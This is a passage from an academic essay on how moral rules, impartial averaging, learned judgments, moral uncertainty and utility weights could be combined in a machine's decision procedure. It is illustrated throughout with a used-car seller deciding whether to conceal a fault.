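2. She treats each option as a lottery in which she has a 1/n chance of becoming each of the n people affected, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances.
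3. If option X gives person i a utility of uᵢ(X), its expected utility for her is (1/n)[u₁(X) + … + uₙ(X)].
4. She therefore ranks the options by average utility.

The essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes a 1955 passage in which Harsanyi claimed that this needs no additional ethical postulates. The arithmetic needs none, but the equal chances are themselves an ethical assumption, because a seller who knows that she is the seller and chooses accordingly makes no mistake about probability.

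If utility in the car sale is linear in money, each extra unit of money is worth the same to everyone. Concealing and disclosing then have the same total, 3,500, and the same average, 1,750, while scrapping averages 500. The observer therefore ranks scrapping last but is indifferent between fraudulent concealment and honest disclosure.

The tie breaks if the buyer is poorer than the seller, because money usually matters more to people who have less of it. If each unit of money is worth twice as much to the buyer as to the seller, the average is (5,000 − 3,000)/2 = 1,000 for concealing and (3,000 + 1,000)/2 = 2,000 for disclosing. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, show that a utilitarian who also objects to income inequality needs a utility function that flattens as income rises. They treat this as a requirement of holding both values, not as a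 finding about happiness. A designer who adopts such a function to meet this requirement is building a moral view into the utility numbers.

Damage to trust would also break the tie. If the fraud becomes known and a hundred later buyers each spend 5 more on inspections, concealment costs other people a further 500 in total, and an observer who counts this cost prefers disclosure.

But neither consideration concerns the deception itself. If the seller is the poorer one and money is worth twice as much to her, concealing the fault gives an average utility of 4,250 and disclosing it gives 3,250, so the observer recommends cheating the buyer. The observer would reach the same verdict if the buyer had known about the fault and overpaid out of vanity. Harsanyi could reply that people prefer not to be deceived, and that utility covers all their preferences, even when they never find out whether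 these were satisfied. The deception would then count, but only as a loss of utility that a large enough gain outweighs.

### What the average measures

Harsanyi had another argument that does not ask anyone to imagine being someone else. It assumes that each person's preferences and the moral ranking all satisfy expected utility theory, and that the moral ranking follows people's preferences whenever these agree. Suppose one coin toss gives either both people a benefit or neither of them, while another gives exactly one of them a benefit. Each person has a half chance either way, so both are indifferent, and the moral ranking must be too. Let V be moral value, with V = 0 when nobody benefits. Then

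½V(both) = ½V(first only) + ½V(second only),

so the value of benefiting both is the sum of the values of benefiting each alone. When only one person is affected, the moral ranking has to follow that person's own utility. Moral value is therefore a weighted sum of individual utilities, though the argument does not establish that the weights are equal.

Someone who cares about equality can reject the first step of this argument. The first coin toss guarantees that the two people end up equally well off, while the second guarantees that one ends up better off than the other. That difference might matter morally even though each person's own chances are the same in both. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several philosophers and economists who reject one of the theorem's premises for prospects under uncertainty.

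Sen raised a different objection, which the economist John Weymark later formalized. Expected utility represents how people choose between lotteries, but does not necessarily measure how well off they are. Suppose welfare can be measured separately, and people are cautious about it, so that everyone is indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and an even chance of 100 or 0. If a welfare of 100 has a utility of 1 and a welfare of 0 has a utility of 0, then a welfare of 25 has a utility of 0.5. A square-root curve fits these values and gives a welfare of 36 a utility of 0.6.

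| Option | Welfare of the two people | Average welfare | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 and 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| B | 36 and 36 | 36 | 0.6 |

A classical utilitarian, who maximizes welfare, chooses A, but Harsanyi's observer chooses B. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote Sen's complaint that the theorem involves "no independent concept of individual utilities". They agree that judging whether the theorem supports utilitarianism requires such a concept, and they propose taking it from the older doctrine of Bentham and Edgeworth. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, attributes the problem to the kind of scale involved. He and Sen held that expected utility theory establishes only an order, whereas utilitarianism needs meaningful amounts.

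Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She denies that "well-being" ever had an independent, precise quantitative meaning that expected utility could fail to match. If she is right, the welfare column in the table doesn't represent a real quantity.

The objection may matter less to someone designing a decision procedure than to someone defending utilitarianism, because B could be the better option whether or not the theory that selects it is called utilitarian. But the objection does weaken the case for trusting the average, because it is not obvious why people's caution about their own gambles should determine how much one person may lose so that another can gain.

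The observer also has to compare utilities across people. Choices between lotteries fix each person's utility scale separately, so they cannot show that money is worth twice as much to the buyer as to the seller. In *Extending the Original Position*, Hammond connects this problem with a critique by the economist Prasanta Pattanaik and suggests letting the observer choose between different probabilities of becoming each person. These choices would reveal her comparisons, although another observer might make different ones.

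### Hare's test

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare arrived at a similar view without imagined lotteries. He held that anyone who judges that she ought to do something prescribes the same for every case with the same general features, whoever is in each position. If the seller thinks she ought to conceal the fault, she must also accept concealment in a case where she is the buyer, with his bank balance and his preferences. If she cannot, she must withdraw the judgment.

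The seller's answers for the two positions may conflict. Hare argued that if the seller fully imagines being the buyer, she acquires preferences about that situation as strong as the buyer's. She then weighs these against her own preferences, as she would weigh two conflicting desires of her own. The result is much the same sum that Harsanyi's observer reaches, and in money terms the same tie. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi argued for the adding up, while Hare took it for granted.

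The test applies only to people who make moral judgments, so a seller can escape it by never claiming that she ought to conceal the fault. Hare also worried about fanatics, such as a Nazi so committed to his ideal that he would want to be killed himself if he turned out to be Jewish. Such a man passes the test if he only has to be able to accept the judgment from every position. In Hare's later version of the test, the preferences of all the Nazi's victims outweigh his own.

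Hare's test exchanges people's positions, whereas Kantian optimization keeps their positions fixed and compares what would happen if everyone acted alike. Gravel and colleagues universalize a person's tastes instead. They imagine Bob, a member of parliament who campaigns against illegal immigration while employing an illegal immigrant as a babysitter. If everyone had Bob's tastes and parliament respected them, the result would be a policy he opposes. Bob can become consistent by sacking the babysitter or changing his politics, but the test does not determine which he should do. Such a test can reveal a conflict, but ranking the options requires more than consistency.

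Hare thought people should mostly follow simple principles, because they are usually in a hurry and biased in their own favor. He thought they should save the full test for choosing those principles and for cases where the principles conflict.

### Writing down rules

Rules are a top-down source of moral judgments because someone specifies them before the case comes up. A rule against deception ranks concealment below the seller's other two options, regardless of how much she and the buyer earn. The rule depends on how she makes her money, which the observer's average leaves out, as well as on who ends up with it. It is also easy to explain to the people it affects.

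Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, take the law as evidence that people can write down much of ordinary morality in this form. They say such a code breaks down when following a rule strictly produces an unacceptable result, often because it means violating another rule, or when a case involves circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

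The rule against deception does not rank disclosing against scrapping, because both are honest. A further duty to benefit others would put disclosing first, since it leaves the buyer with 500 instead of nothing. But more rules mean more conflicts. Suppose the seller has promised her brother, who damaged the car, not to tell anyone about the fault. Disclosing would now break a promise, and concealing would deceive the buyer. Scrapping does neither, so it ranks above both, and the other two remain unranked against each other unless one duty takes priority. She would then destroy a car worth 3,500 to the buyer to protect her brother from embarrassment.

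Many people would say that the promise matters less here. W. D. Ross, who listed duties such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs and not harming others in *The Right and the Good* (1930), denied that they have a fixed order of priority and left it to judgment which one prevails in a given case. Aristotle said something similar about law. As Greene and colleagues describe his account, a good judge also needs equity, the ability to correct or supplement a rule where strict application fails. This is a plausible description of good judges, but a designer who hoped that rules would replace judgment still needs a source of judgment.

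Even when a rule is clear, someone has to decide what it covers. In a standard example from the philosophy of law, a ban on vehicles in a park seems to exclude ambulances and wheelchairs but not drones. Similarly, a seller who never mentions a fault, and is never asked about it, has not lied in the strict sense, so a ban on lying may not cover her. Greene and colleagues point out that a machine faces this difficulty with every such rule, because nobody can specify "don't lie" as a list of movements to avoid. The machine has to recognize which statements would be lies in the circumstances, and that may require something close to general intelligence.

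### Learning from people's judgments

A designer can also work from the bottom up by collecting judgments about particular cases and generalizing from them. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) does this for the rule against cutting in line.

The researchers recruited 407 people online in 2020 and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and judged, yes or no, whether someone with a particular reason could go to the front. The three settings included 25 reasons in total. Participants also rated how much better or worse off the person cutting in and various people in the line would be, how likely the situation was, and how people would fare if everyone in that situation did the same.

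Their answers fit neither a flat ban on cutting in line nor a ban that exempts only people who do not want the main service. According to the paper's appendix, about 89% of participants would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go first at the deli, but only 21% would let someone who just wants a sandwich do so, although both want the main service. Only 31% would allow it for a customer who does not want the main service but has a series of questions about next week's catering order. The appendix figures seem to cover about 400 people, so they may include some who failed the attention check.

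The rating about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with the judgments. The size of the benefit to the person cutting in had no clear influence.

Awad and colleagues then built a model to predict each participant's answer from the setting, the reason and that participant's own ratings. The model extends CP-nets, which are compact sets of conditional preferences. The better of its two versions was right 78.7% of the time, the same as XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. That is only about 7 percentage points better than always guessing the majority's answer for each reason, which the appendix figures imply would be right about 72% of the time. An advantage of the model is that people can inspect how it reaches its answers.

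Judgments like these can reflect deception and other things that a sum of gains omits. Levine and colleagues (2024) propose that people decide whether someone may break a rule by imagining what those affected would agree to in a negotiation. No buyer would agree to let the seller hide the fault and keep the extra 2,000.

The main objection is that common judgments may be wrong. Large majorities have accepted slavery, and a system that learned from them would have ranked it as permissible. In an earlier version of their paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) describe the work as descriptive ethics, which concerns what people think is right rather than what is right. The percentages also measure how many people accept an action, not how wrong it is. An action that 31% of people accept could be worse than one that 21% accept, if the first is a serious wrong that people disagree about and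 the second is a trivial one that most people recognize.

One response is to give more weight to judgments that people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. This should remove some errors, but not prejudices that such people share. Another is to let rules and judgments correct each other, which John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Greene and colleagues sketch something similar for machines, which would start with simple rules and learn more complex ones, or learn when to trust their own estimates of costs and benefits. Combining rules with learning from examples seems more promising than using either alone, because rules tend to fail on exceptions their author did not foresee, while learning tends to fail on exceptions unlike any of the examples.

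### Choosing between moral theories

A careful person may remain unsure whether to rank options by average welfare, by duties or by something else. If she follows only the theory she finds most plausible, a theory she thinks 49% likely to be true can have no influence on her ranking. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that she should treat moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. When the theories are comparable, she should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is a number for how strongly the theory favors it. To calculate the expected value, she multiplies the option's choiceworthiness under each theory by how likely she thinks that theory is to be true, then adds the results.

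In the original car sale, disclosure and concealment tie when people's gains are added up, so even the slightest credence in a duty not to deceive is enough to rank disclosure first. A harder case is the variant in which concealment brings the seller 6,000 and still costs the buyer 1,500. Suppose she is 80% confident in a theory that adds up people's gains and 20% confident in one that forbids deception, and that deceiving the buyer is as bad on the second theory as a loss of 5,000 is on the first.

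| Option | Adding up gains (80%) | Duty not to deceive (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal | 4,500 | −5,000 | 2,600 |
| Disclose | 3,500 | 0 | 2,800 |
| Scrap | 1,000 | 0 | 800 |

She should disclose the fault, even though she thinks it 80% likely that concealing it would be better. As with insurance, she gives up a likely but modest moral gain to avoid the risk of a serious wrong.

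But this result depends on the figure of 5,000. If the figure were below 4,000, she should conceal the fault, and neither theory provides the exchange rate. Someone who believes in a duty not to deceive may have no view about how many units of welfare a deception is worth. Comparing theories is harder than comparing the buyer's utility with the seller's, because two people at least have similar bodies and needs.

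In 2000, Ted Lockhart proposed putting theories on a common scale by treating the distance between the best and worst available options as the same for each. Each theory's worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. On the first theory, concealing then scores 1, disclosing (3,500 − 1,000)/3,500 = 0.71 and scrapping 0. On the second, concealing scores 0 and the other two options score 1. With the same credences, concealing gets 0.80 and disclosing 0.77, so by this method she should deceive the buyer.

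Now suppose she notices that she could also burn the car, which would neither benefit nor deceive anyone. Burning becomes the worst option on the first theory, so disclosing rises to 3,500/4,500 = 0.78 on that theory. Disclosing now scores 0.82 overall while concealing still scores 0.80, so she should now be honest. It seems implausible that being able to burn the car should affect whether she may cheat a buyer. Measuring the range over all conceivable options would avoid this problem, but many theories set no limit on how good or bad an option can be.

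Theories with very high stakes cause problems even when the scales are comparable. If the seller gives the duty not to deceive a credence of only 1%, that duty still decides the matter as long as deception counts as worse than a loss of 99,000. No finite number can represent a duty that no gain could outweigh. If she enters violating it as minus infinity, any credence above zero rules out deception, and when two such duties conflict, every option scores minus infinity.

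## Letting moral rules exclude options before preferences choose

If no gain could outweigh a duty, the agent does not need to give it a number. She can treat it as a rule that removes some of her options, and then choose whichever of the rest she likes best. In the car sale, the seller would most like to conceal the fault, then to disclose it, then to scrap the car. A rule against deceiving the buyer removes concealment. She prefers the 3,000 from disclosing the fault to the 1,000 from scrapping the car, so she discloses it.

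This is the simplest way to combine moral rules with preferences, and it is easy to design because nobody has to decide how much money a deception is worth.

The rule protects the buyer from fraud but does nothing else for him. Suppose the scrapyard raised its offer to 3,200. The seller would scrap the car for an extra 200, and the buyer would miss a gain of 500. Some people would count the seller's freedom to do this as an advantage, because a few firm prohibitions leave everyone room to run their own lives. Anyone who thinks the seller should help the buyer when it costs her so little needs a further rule.

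Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a hard constraint. *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) describes each option by the values of several variables, and a hard constraint forbids certain combinations of values. In the car sale, one variable could be whether the seller sells or scraps the car, and another whether she reveals the fault. The rule forbids selling the car without revealing the fault. An option is impermissible if it violates a constraint, permissible if it is one of several that satisfy them all, and obligatory if it is the only one that does. Scrapping the car and selling it with the fault revealed are both permissible, but the second would become obligatory if the scrapyard closed.

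Loreggia and colleagues see this as a natural model of Kant's ethics, though they admit that his criteria for wrong actions are very different from a list of forbidden combinations. They suggest writing a separate set of constraints for each domain.

### Side constraints

Robert Nozick defended rules of this sort in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), calling them side constraints and distinguishing them from goals. Suppose the seller could ruin a crooked rival by deceiving one buyer, and the rival would otherwise have deceived five. She should deceive the one if her goal is to minimize deception, but a side constraint forbids it because it limits what she herself may do. Tarsney uses cases like this in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* to test whether a theory contains a constraint. He also applies the test to a person's own future actions. Someone who accepts a constraint against lying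 will not tell one lie now, even to avoid telling five later.

This can look paradoxical, since anyone who thinks deception is terrible seems to have a reason to want less of it. Nozick answered that there are only individual people with separate lives, and no larger being whose losses in one place are made up by gains in another. The one buyer gets nothing in return for being deceived, which explains why he has a complaint. But each of the other five would have one too, and people who find the paradox troubling usually point to those five complaints.

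### Constraints that people impose on themselves

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen described a person who first narrows the menu to the options she considers permissible, and then picks the one she most prefers. This raises the question of whether she differs from a person who simply has other preferences.

If the rule removes the same options from every menu, an observer can combine it with the seller's preferences into a single preference ordering. This ordering ranks every permissible option above every forbidden one and keeps the seller's own order within each group, which puts disclose first, then scrap, then conceal. A seller who maximized this ordering would choose as the rule-following seller does whenever at least one permissible option was available.

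A single ordering cannot represent a person's choices if the menu affects what is permissible, as it did for Erna, the dinner guest who declined the last apple. Sen pointed out that an observer can still construct a different ordering for each menu, with that menu's permissible options at the top. Because this is always possible, we learn nothing about the person from being able to do it.

The two descriptions also imply different motives. The rule-following seller would still like the 5,000. If she learned that buyers in this market always hire their own inspectors and expect sellers to keep quiet, she might decide that silence deceived nobody, and say nothing. A seller who preferred disclosing would have no reason to change. A designer who replaces the rule with the rewritten ordering loses this information and will not know what to do when circumstances change.

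### When the moral ranking has gaps

Rossi used two CP-nets, one for each ordering, to illustrate her idea of giving the moral order priority. A program would merge them into one. She also asked what properties the combined ordering should have. Transitivity is an obvious candidate because she had required it of individual preferences, but the combined ordering can fail to be transitive if the moral order leaves some options unranked.

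Suppose a woman wants to part with an old car that still runs well. She would most like to give it to her nephew (x). Failing that, she would rather sell it (y) than give it to a rural clinic (z). The nephew already has a car and the clinic has none, so she accepts that z is morally better than x. She makes no other moral comparison, because she needs the money and owes nobody a gift. If she gives morality priority one pair at a time, she gets:

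- z over x, because z is morally better
- x over y, because she prefers it and the moral ranking is silent
- y over z, for the same reason

This is a cycle, so each option loses to another, even though her preferences are transitive and her moral ranking contains only one comparison.

The trouble comes from treating unranked options as if they were tied. In a complete moral ranking, if x tied with y and y tied with z, then x would also tie with z. Preferences would only break ties, much as second letters order words in a dictionary only when the first letters match, and the resulting ranking would be transitive. Here, however, x and y are unranked, as are y and z, yet z is morally better than x.

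She can avoid the cycle by first removing from the whole menu any option that is morally worse than another one on it. When all three options are available, she removes x because z is morally better, and then sells the car because she prefers y to z. If the clinic finds a car elsewhere, only x and y remain. Since y is not morally better than x, she keeps both options and gives the car to her nephew. Her choice between x and y therefore depends on whether z is available, even though she would not choose z in either case.

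This breaks the same consistency condition as Erna's politeness, but that alone does not make it a mistake. Sen gave the example of someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine, because he has learned something about the host from the larger menu. Similarly, giving a car to a nephew while a clinic goes without one may not be the same act as giving it to him when nobody needs it more.

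But this only explains why she might drop x. Selling the car is an odd way to respond to the clinic's need, because the nephew loses his present, the clinic still has no car, and she has the money. The philosopher Joe Horton described a case with higher stakes in 2017. A building is about to collapse on two children, and a bystander can save one or both, but he will lose his arms whether he saves one or two. Most people think that he may do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great, but that it would be wrong to save only one when saving both requires no greater sacrifice. If he is unwilling to save both, it then seems that he should let both die.

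In the case of the car, it seems better to say that the method treats a moral comparison as a prohibition. The clinic may be the better recipient even if choosing the nephew isn't wrong, and in that case x should remain an option. If choosing him is wrong, her choice rightly depends on the clinic's need, but the designer has to establish that it is wrong separately, because this doesn't follow from the ranking. If the ranking alone could exclude x, a dealer who wants the car could get her to sell it just by reminding her of a clinic she has no intention of helping.

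In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach distinguishes prohibitions that depend only on the act from those that also depend on the alternatives. A ban on deception usually depends only on the act, so it removes concealment from every menu and the difficulty does not arise. Smith and Jackson (2006) observed in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that utilitarianism also has an absolute prohibition, on doing anything that fails to maximize utility, but this one depends on the alternatives.

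### When every option breaks a rule

The seller who promised her brother to keep the fault secret could still scrap the car without breaking a rule. But if she has also promised the buyer that he will have the car today, and believes it is wrong to destroy a usable car, then scrapping it is forbidden too, and the rules exclude all three options. Doing nothing would also break her promise to the buyer.

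Even if she faces a genuine dilemma and will do wrong whatever she does, she still has to act, and some wrongs are worse than others. Lee-Stronach requires that in a forced choice between two otherwise equally good acts, if one is less wrongful, only that one is permissible. He proves that a theory cannot meet this condition if it judges each act without comparing it to the alternatives and allows some risks of wrongdoing but not others. Such a theory forbids both acts and gives no further guidance.

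Soft constraints provide a way to compare them. Where a hard constraint only separates what is allowed from what is not, a soft constraint gives each combination of values a grade. Loreggia and colleagues describe two main ways to put the grades together. Weighted constraints assign costs and add them up, and the best option has the lowest total. Fuzzy constraints give scores between 0 and 1, and an option is only as good as its lowest score, so what matters is its worst violation. Suppose the seller grades the seriousness of each wrong out of 10:

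| Option | Wrongs | Total | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal | Deceiving the buyer (9) | 9 | 9 |
| Disclose | Breaking the promise to her brother (6) | 6 | 6 |
| Scrap | Breaking the promise to the buyer (5), wasting the car (5) | 10 | 5 |

She should disclose if each option's violations are added up, but scrap the car if only the worst violation counts. Both methods have odd consequences. Adding makes scrapping worse than fraud, because two moderate wrongs add up to more than a serious one. Looking only at the worst violation would still favor scrapping if it broke ten equally serious promises instead of one. Loreggia and colleagues connect addition with utilitarianism, and ask which properties a method should have for use in ethics. They raise the possibility that combining two ethical grades should never produce a better grade than either, a condition that both methods meet.

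Some people believe that no number of small wrongs could add up to a great one. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, calls one moral requirement lexically prior to another if a single violation of the first is worse than any number of violations of the second. His main example is the view that one should never take an innocent life to spare any number of people mild headaches. Finite penalties cannot represent this view if each headache adds the same amount, because enough headaches would outweigh a death. Smith instead gives each outcome a list of numbers. A death is ⟨−1, 0⟩ and a million headaches are ⟨0, −1,000,000⟩. One compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal.

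Ranking violations like this doesn't turn constraints into goals. The seller still may not deceive one buyer to stop a rival from deceiving five, because she can permissibly leave the rival alone. The ranking applies only when she has no permissible option. If several options tie for the least serious violation, her preferences can decide between them. She will still have wronged someone and may owe her brother an apology, which a procedure that outputs only its final choice would not show.

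A different problem arises if a permissible option exists but would lead to disaster. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) notes that deontologists disagree about this. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, while others allow exceptions, especially if breaking the rule is the only way to avoid catastrophe. Nozick mentioned the question and largely set it aside. Allowing exceptions seems right for promises and lies, but then someone has to say how bad a disaster must be to justify one. Exceptions also change the role of preferences, because if the stakes are high enough to justify a lie, the agent probably ought to tell it whether or not she wants to.

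### Rules and uncertainty

Almost everything people do carries some chance of breaking a rule. Suppose a car dealer accepts a rule against selling an unsafe car as safe. She may miss a defect however carefully she inspects a car. If the rule excludes any option that might violate it, she can never sell a car as safe. If it excludes only options she is certain would violate it, it will hardly ever stop her, since she can almost never be certain.

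One compromise is to set a limit on the risk, say 5%, but such a limit can allow each sale on its own while ruling out the sales together. Suppose each car has a 4% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others. Each sale is within the limit, but the chance that at least one of two cars is unsafe is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so selling both exceeds it. If she sells fifty cars, the chance is about 87%.

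Smith and Jackson illustrate the problem with a case, described by Tarsney, in which two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. The rule permits killing someone who is attacking others on purpose, but never someone who is endangering them by accident. If the chance that each skier is innocent is just below the limit, one should shoot the first and one should shoot the second. But one should not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is above the limit.

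The dealer could instead apply her limit to a whole year's business. To keep the total chance below 5% over fifty sales, she would have to reduce the risk for each car to about 0.1%. This is a sensible way to run a garage, but the rule provides no basis for counting by the year. If she counted over her whole career, the same inspection might no longer be good enough.

Tarsney thinks limits can be justified without choosing a number arbitrarily. He uses stochastic dominance, in which one option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In his example, a man has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. The game is worth 20 to him and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise ranks above all values of this kind, and breaking one ranks below them. The chance that he promised is p.

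| Chance of a value of at least | 5 | 20 | A promise kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 1 | p | p |
| Going to the game | 1 − p | 1 − p | 0 |

Painting dominates when p ≥ 1 − p, so he must help his friend if the chance that he promised is at least one half. The prisoner's dilemma works the same way if a player accepts a duty to cooperate with anyone who cooperates. She must then cooperate if she thinks the other player is at least 50% likely to cooperate.

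The limit can be lower if the man is also unsure how much he would enjoy the game. In Tarsney's example, a one-in-three chance that his team loses lowers it to 0.4. Even so, the argument gives the same limit for white lies as for killing, and few people would want a judge to punish a defendant with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that dominance only sets a minimum, and that deontologists can argue for stricter rules on other grounds. But he accepts the difficulty. Once the limit depends on how serious the violation would be as well as how likely it is, multiplying the two is hard to avoid.

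Tarsney proposes to judge each choice about the skiers separately. He thinks deontologists have a principled reason to treat risks this way, because a person who refuses to tell one lie in order to avoid five is already judging each choice by itself. Even if someone could shoot both skiers with a single bullet, Tarsney would count this as two choices. But if she can only shoot both or neither, there is just one choice, its risk is over the limit, and she has to let all twenty people die. She may therefore shoot both skiers with one bullet only if she could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

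His view is easier to accept in the car dealer's case. Most people who drive for a living know they will probably hurt someone if they do it for long enough, and few would say they should therefore stop. But people would expect a dealer who plans to sell fifty cars to consider the cars together, at least when deciding how good an inspection to pay for.

Lee-Stronach agrees with the critics that a fixed limit fails. He proves that if a theory judges acts only by their own riskiness, and allows some risks but not others, it will sometimes give different verdicts on the same acts depending on whether one describes them individually or together. But he argues that other rules do better, including one that ranks acts first by their expected wrongdoing and uses the good they do only to break ties. This rule never forbids everything, because some option always carries the least risk. In Smith's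 example, a doctor must choose between three drugs for a fatal disease, all of which might kill the patient. She should pick the one least likely to do so.

But the rule is very strict whenever a safer option exists. As Smith points out, driving to the pharmacy for a friend's headache pills might kill a pedestrian, and under the rule any such chance, however small, outweighs any number of headaches. The dealer could not sell cars either, since staying at home is safer.

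Lee-Stronach's other rule is less strict. When an act is also wrong, the value of the good it does can rise only toward a ceiling, which is set below the disvalue of the wrong. Suppose a violation counts for −100 and the good it brings can never count for more than 80. Then no benefit can justify a violation that is certain to occur, but a benefit of 10 can justify a 4% risk of one, which has an expected disvalue of 4. The problem is that a large enough benefit could also justify a 79% risk. Lee-Stronach defends such ceilings by arguing that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it. This helps explain why happiness produced by torturing a child might count for little, but it does not explain why a high chance of torturing one should be acceptable.

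Smith develops another approach, which he credits to earlier work by Lee-Stronach. One ignores any outcome whose probability is below some tiny limit, then ranks the options in order of priority as before. The drive to the pharmacy becomes permissible, while deliberately killing someone to prevent headaches remains forbidden.

But whether a risk is tiny can depend on how one divides up the outcomes. In an example from Smith, a woman offers her friend a headache pill from a pile of 10 million, and she may ignore any risk below one in 5 million. If one pill is poisoned, she can ignore the risk. If ten are poisoned, she can still ignore it if she counts each poisoned pill as a separate outcome with a chance of one in 10 million, but not if she counts being poisoned as a single outcome with a chance of one in a million. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) raises the same objection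 to ignoring small probabilities in general, and adds that people who do so will not care whether they take a small risk or a much smaller one.

Smith's solution is to define negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. A crash caused by a sudden brake failure is abnormal, in that it calls for an explanation. Picking a poisoned pill out of the pile seems no more abnormal than picking any other, so that risk would count even if it were tiny. This definition matches how many people think about everyday risks. However, it could be too lenient toward a dealer if faults in used cars are fairly common but each has an unusual cause.

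Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, argues that the central ideas of simple decision theory need not deter deontologists. According to Tarsney, Lazar gives moral verdicts finite values and multiplies them by probabilities. The dealer's two sales then count as 0.08 of a violation whether she considers them together or separately, so the problem of the skiers does not arise. But a large enough gain could outweigh any duty, and Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology.

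## Giving moral considerations a weight in the agent's utility

A seller who obeys a rule against deception may still want the 5,000. Morality can also enter her decision by changing what she wants overall. We add moral terms to her utility, and she chooses the option with the highest total. She can then treat conflicts between duties, and risks of breaking them, like any other trade-off. But somebody has to decide how large the terms are and what they depend on, such as how other people fare or what kind of act she performs.

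### Caring how others fare

Economists call a concern for other people's payoffs a social preference. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of models and experiments, dates the first utility functions of this kind to the 1970s. In the simplest one, the seller's utility is her own gain plus w times the buyer's. The weight w is 0 if she is selfish and 1 if she cares about his money as much as her own.

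Concealing the fault is then worth 5,000 − 1,500w to her, and disclosing it 3,000 + 500w. Disclosing is worth more only if 2,000w > 2,000, or w > 1, so she will commit the fraud if she values her own money even slightly more than his.

A w above 1 would make her honest, but it would also make her give him the car for free, because she would value each unit of money more if he had it than if she did.

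In the prisoner's dilemma, a moderate weight w on the other player's payoff is enough to produce cooperation. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, she cooperates when w is above 1/3, whatever she expects the other to do. Wolpert, Jamison and colleagues suggest in *Strategic Choice of Preferences* that people learn over their lifetimes to adopt preferences like this because these serve the preferences they started with. Like Gauthier's argument, this requires that others can tell what kind of person they are dealing with.

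A person might instead care about the gap between herself and others. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that such a concern could explain why people sometimes exploit their bargaining power and sometimes do not. For two people with payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, the first person's utility is

uᵢ = xᵢ − α·max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β·max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

Here α measures how much she dislikes being behind and β how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α.

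The seller gains 6,500 more than the buyer if she conceals the fault and 2,500 more if she discloses it. Concealing is worth 5,000 − 6,500β to her and disclosing is worth 3,000 − 2,500β, so she discloses the fault if β is above 0.5. Inequality aversion can make her honest when altruism does not, because each unit she takes from the buyer widens the gap between them by two.

But her honesty now depends on who is better off. Suppose the buyer is already 50,000 richer than she is, and she compares their final wealth rather than their gains from the sale. Cheating him narrows the gap, so her dislike of inequality gives her another reason to cheat.

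In the prisoner's dilemma, inequality aversion makes an agent's cooperation depend on what the other player does. If the other player cooperates, she gets 3 by cooperating and 4 − 4β by defecting, so she cooperates when β is above 1/4. If he defects, she gets −4α by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she defects. She behaves much like a constrained maximizer, although she has made no bargain.

### A cost of doing wrong

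None of these terms mentions deception. To include it, subtract a fixed cost d from any option in which the seller deceives someone. She now discloses the fault only if 3,000 + 500w > 5,000 − 1,500w − d, which simplifies to

d > 2,000(1 − w).

A selfish seller needs a d above 2,000, but if w is 0.25, a d above 1,500 is enough. The cost can represent a commitment in Sen's sense or a feeling such as guilt.

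The cost d protects the buyer from fraud, and w gives the seller a reason to help him when honesty doesn't require it. If w is above 0.4, for example, she will sell him the car even when the scrapyard offers 3,200.

### Every finite weight has a price

Suppose w is 0.25 and d is 1,800. The seller is honest with a buyer who would pay 5,000 for the car with the fault hidden. But if he would pay 6,000, hiding the fault brings her 3,000 more than an honest sale and costs him the same amount. That is worth 3,000 × 0.75 = 2,250 to her, which is more than d, so she cheats him. She cheats anyone who would pay more than 5,400, and a larger d only raises this threshold. Because d is fixed, it prevents small frauds but permits large ones, which is the reverse of what most people would want.

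One could make the cost proportional to the harm, say c for each unit the buyer loses by being deceived. The seller is then honest if c is above 1 − w, however large the fraud. But she will still deceive the buyer if a third party pays her enough. If the manufacturer offers her a bribe to keep quiet about the fault, she accepts any amount above 2,000(w + c − 1), which is 500 if w is 0.25 and c is 1.

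Letting other considerations outweigh deception isn't always a defect. Most people think one should lie to save a life, and a finite d allows for that. It seems wrong, though, that the seller's own profit can outweigh the deception in the same way as saving somebody's life can. A designer could let only other people's gains count against d, but morality would then come first and the seller's preferences second, and the procedure would no longer maximize a simple sum.

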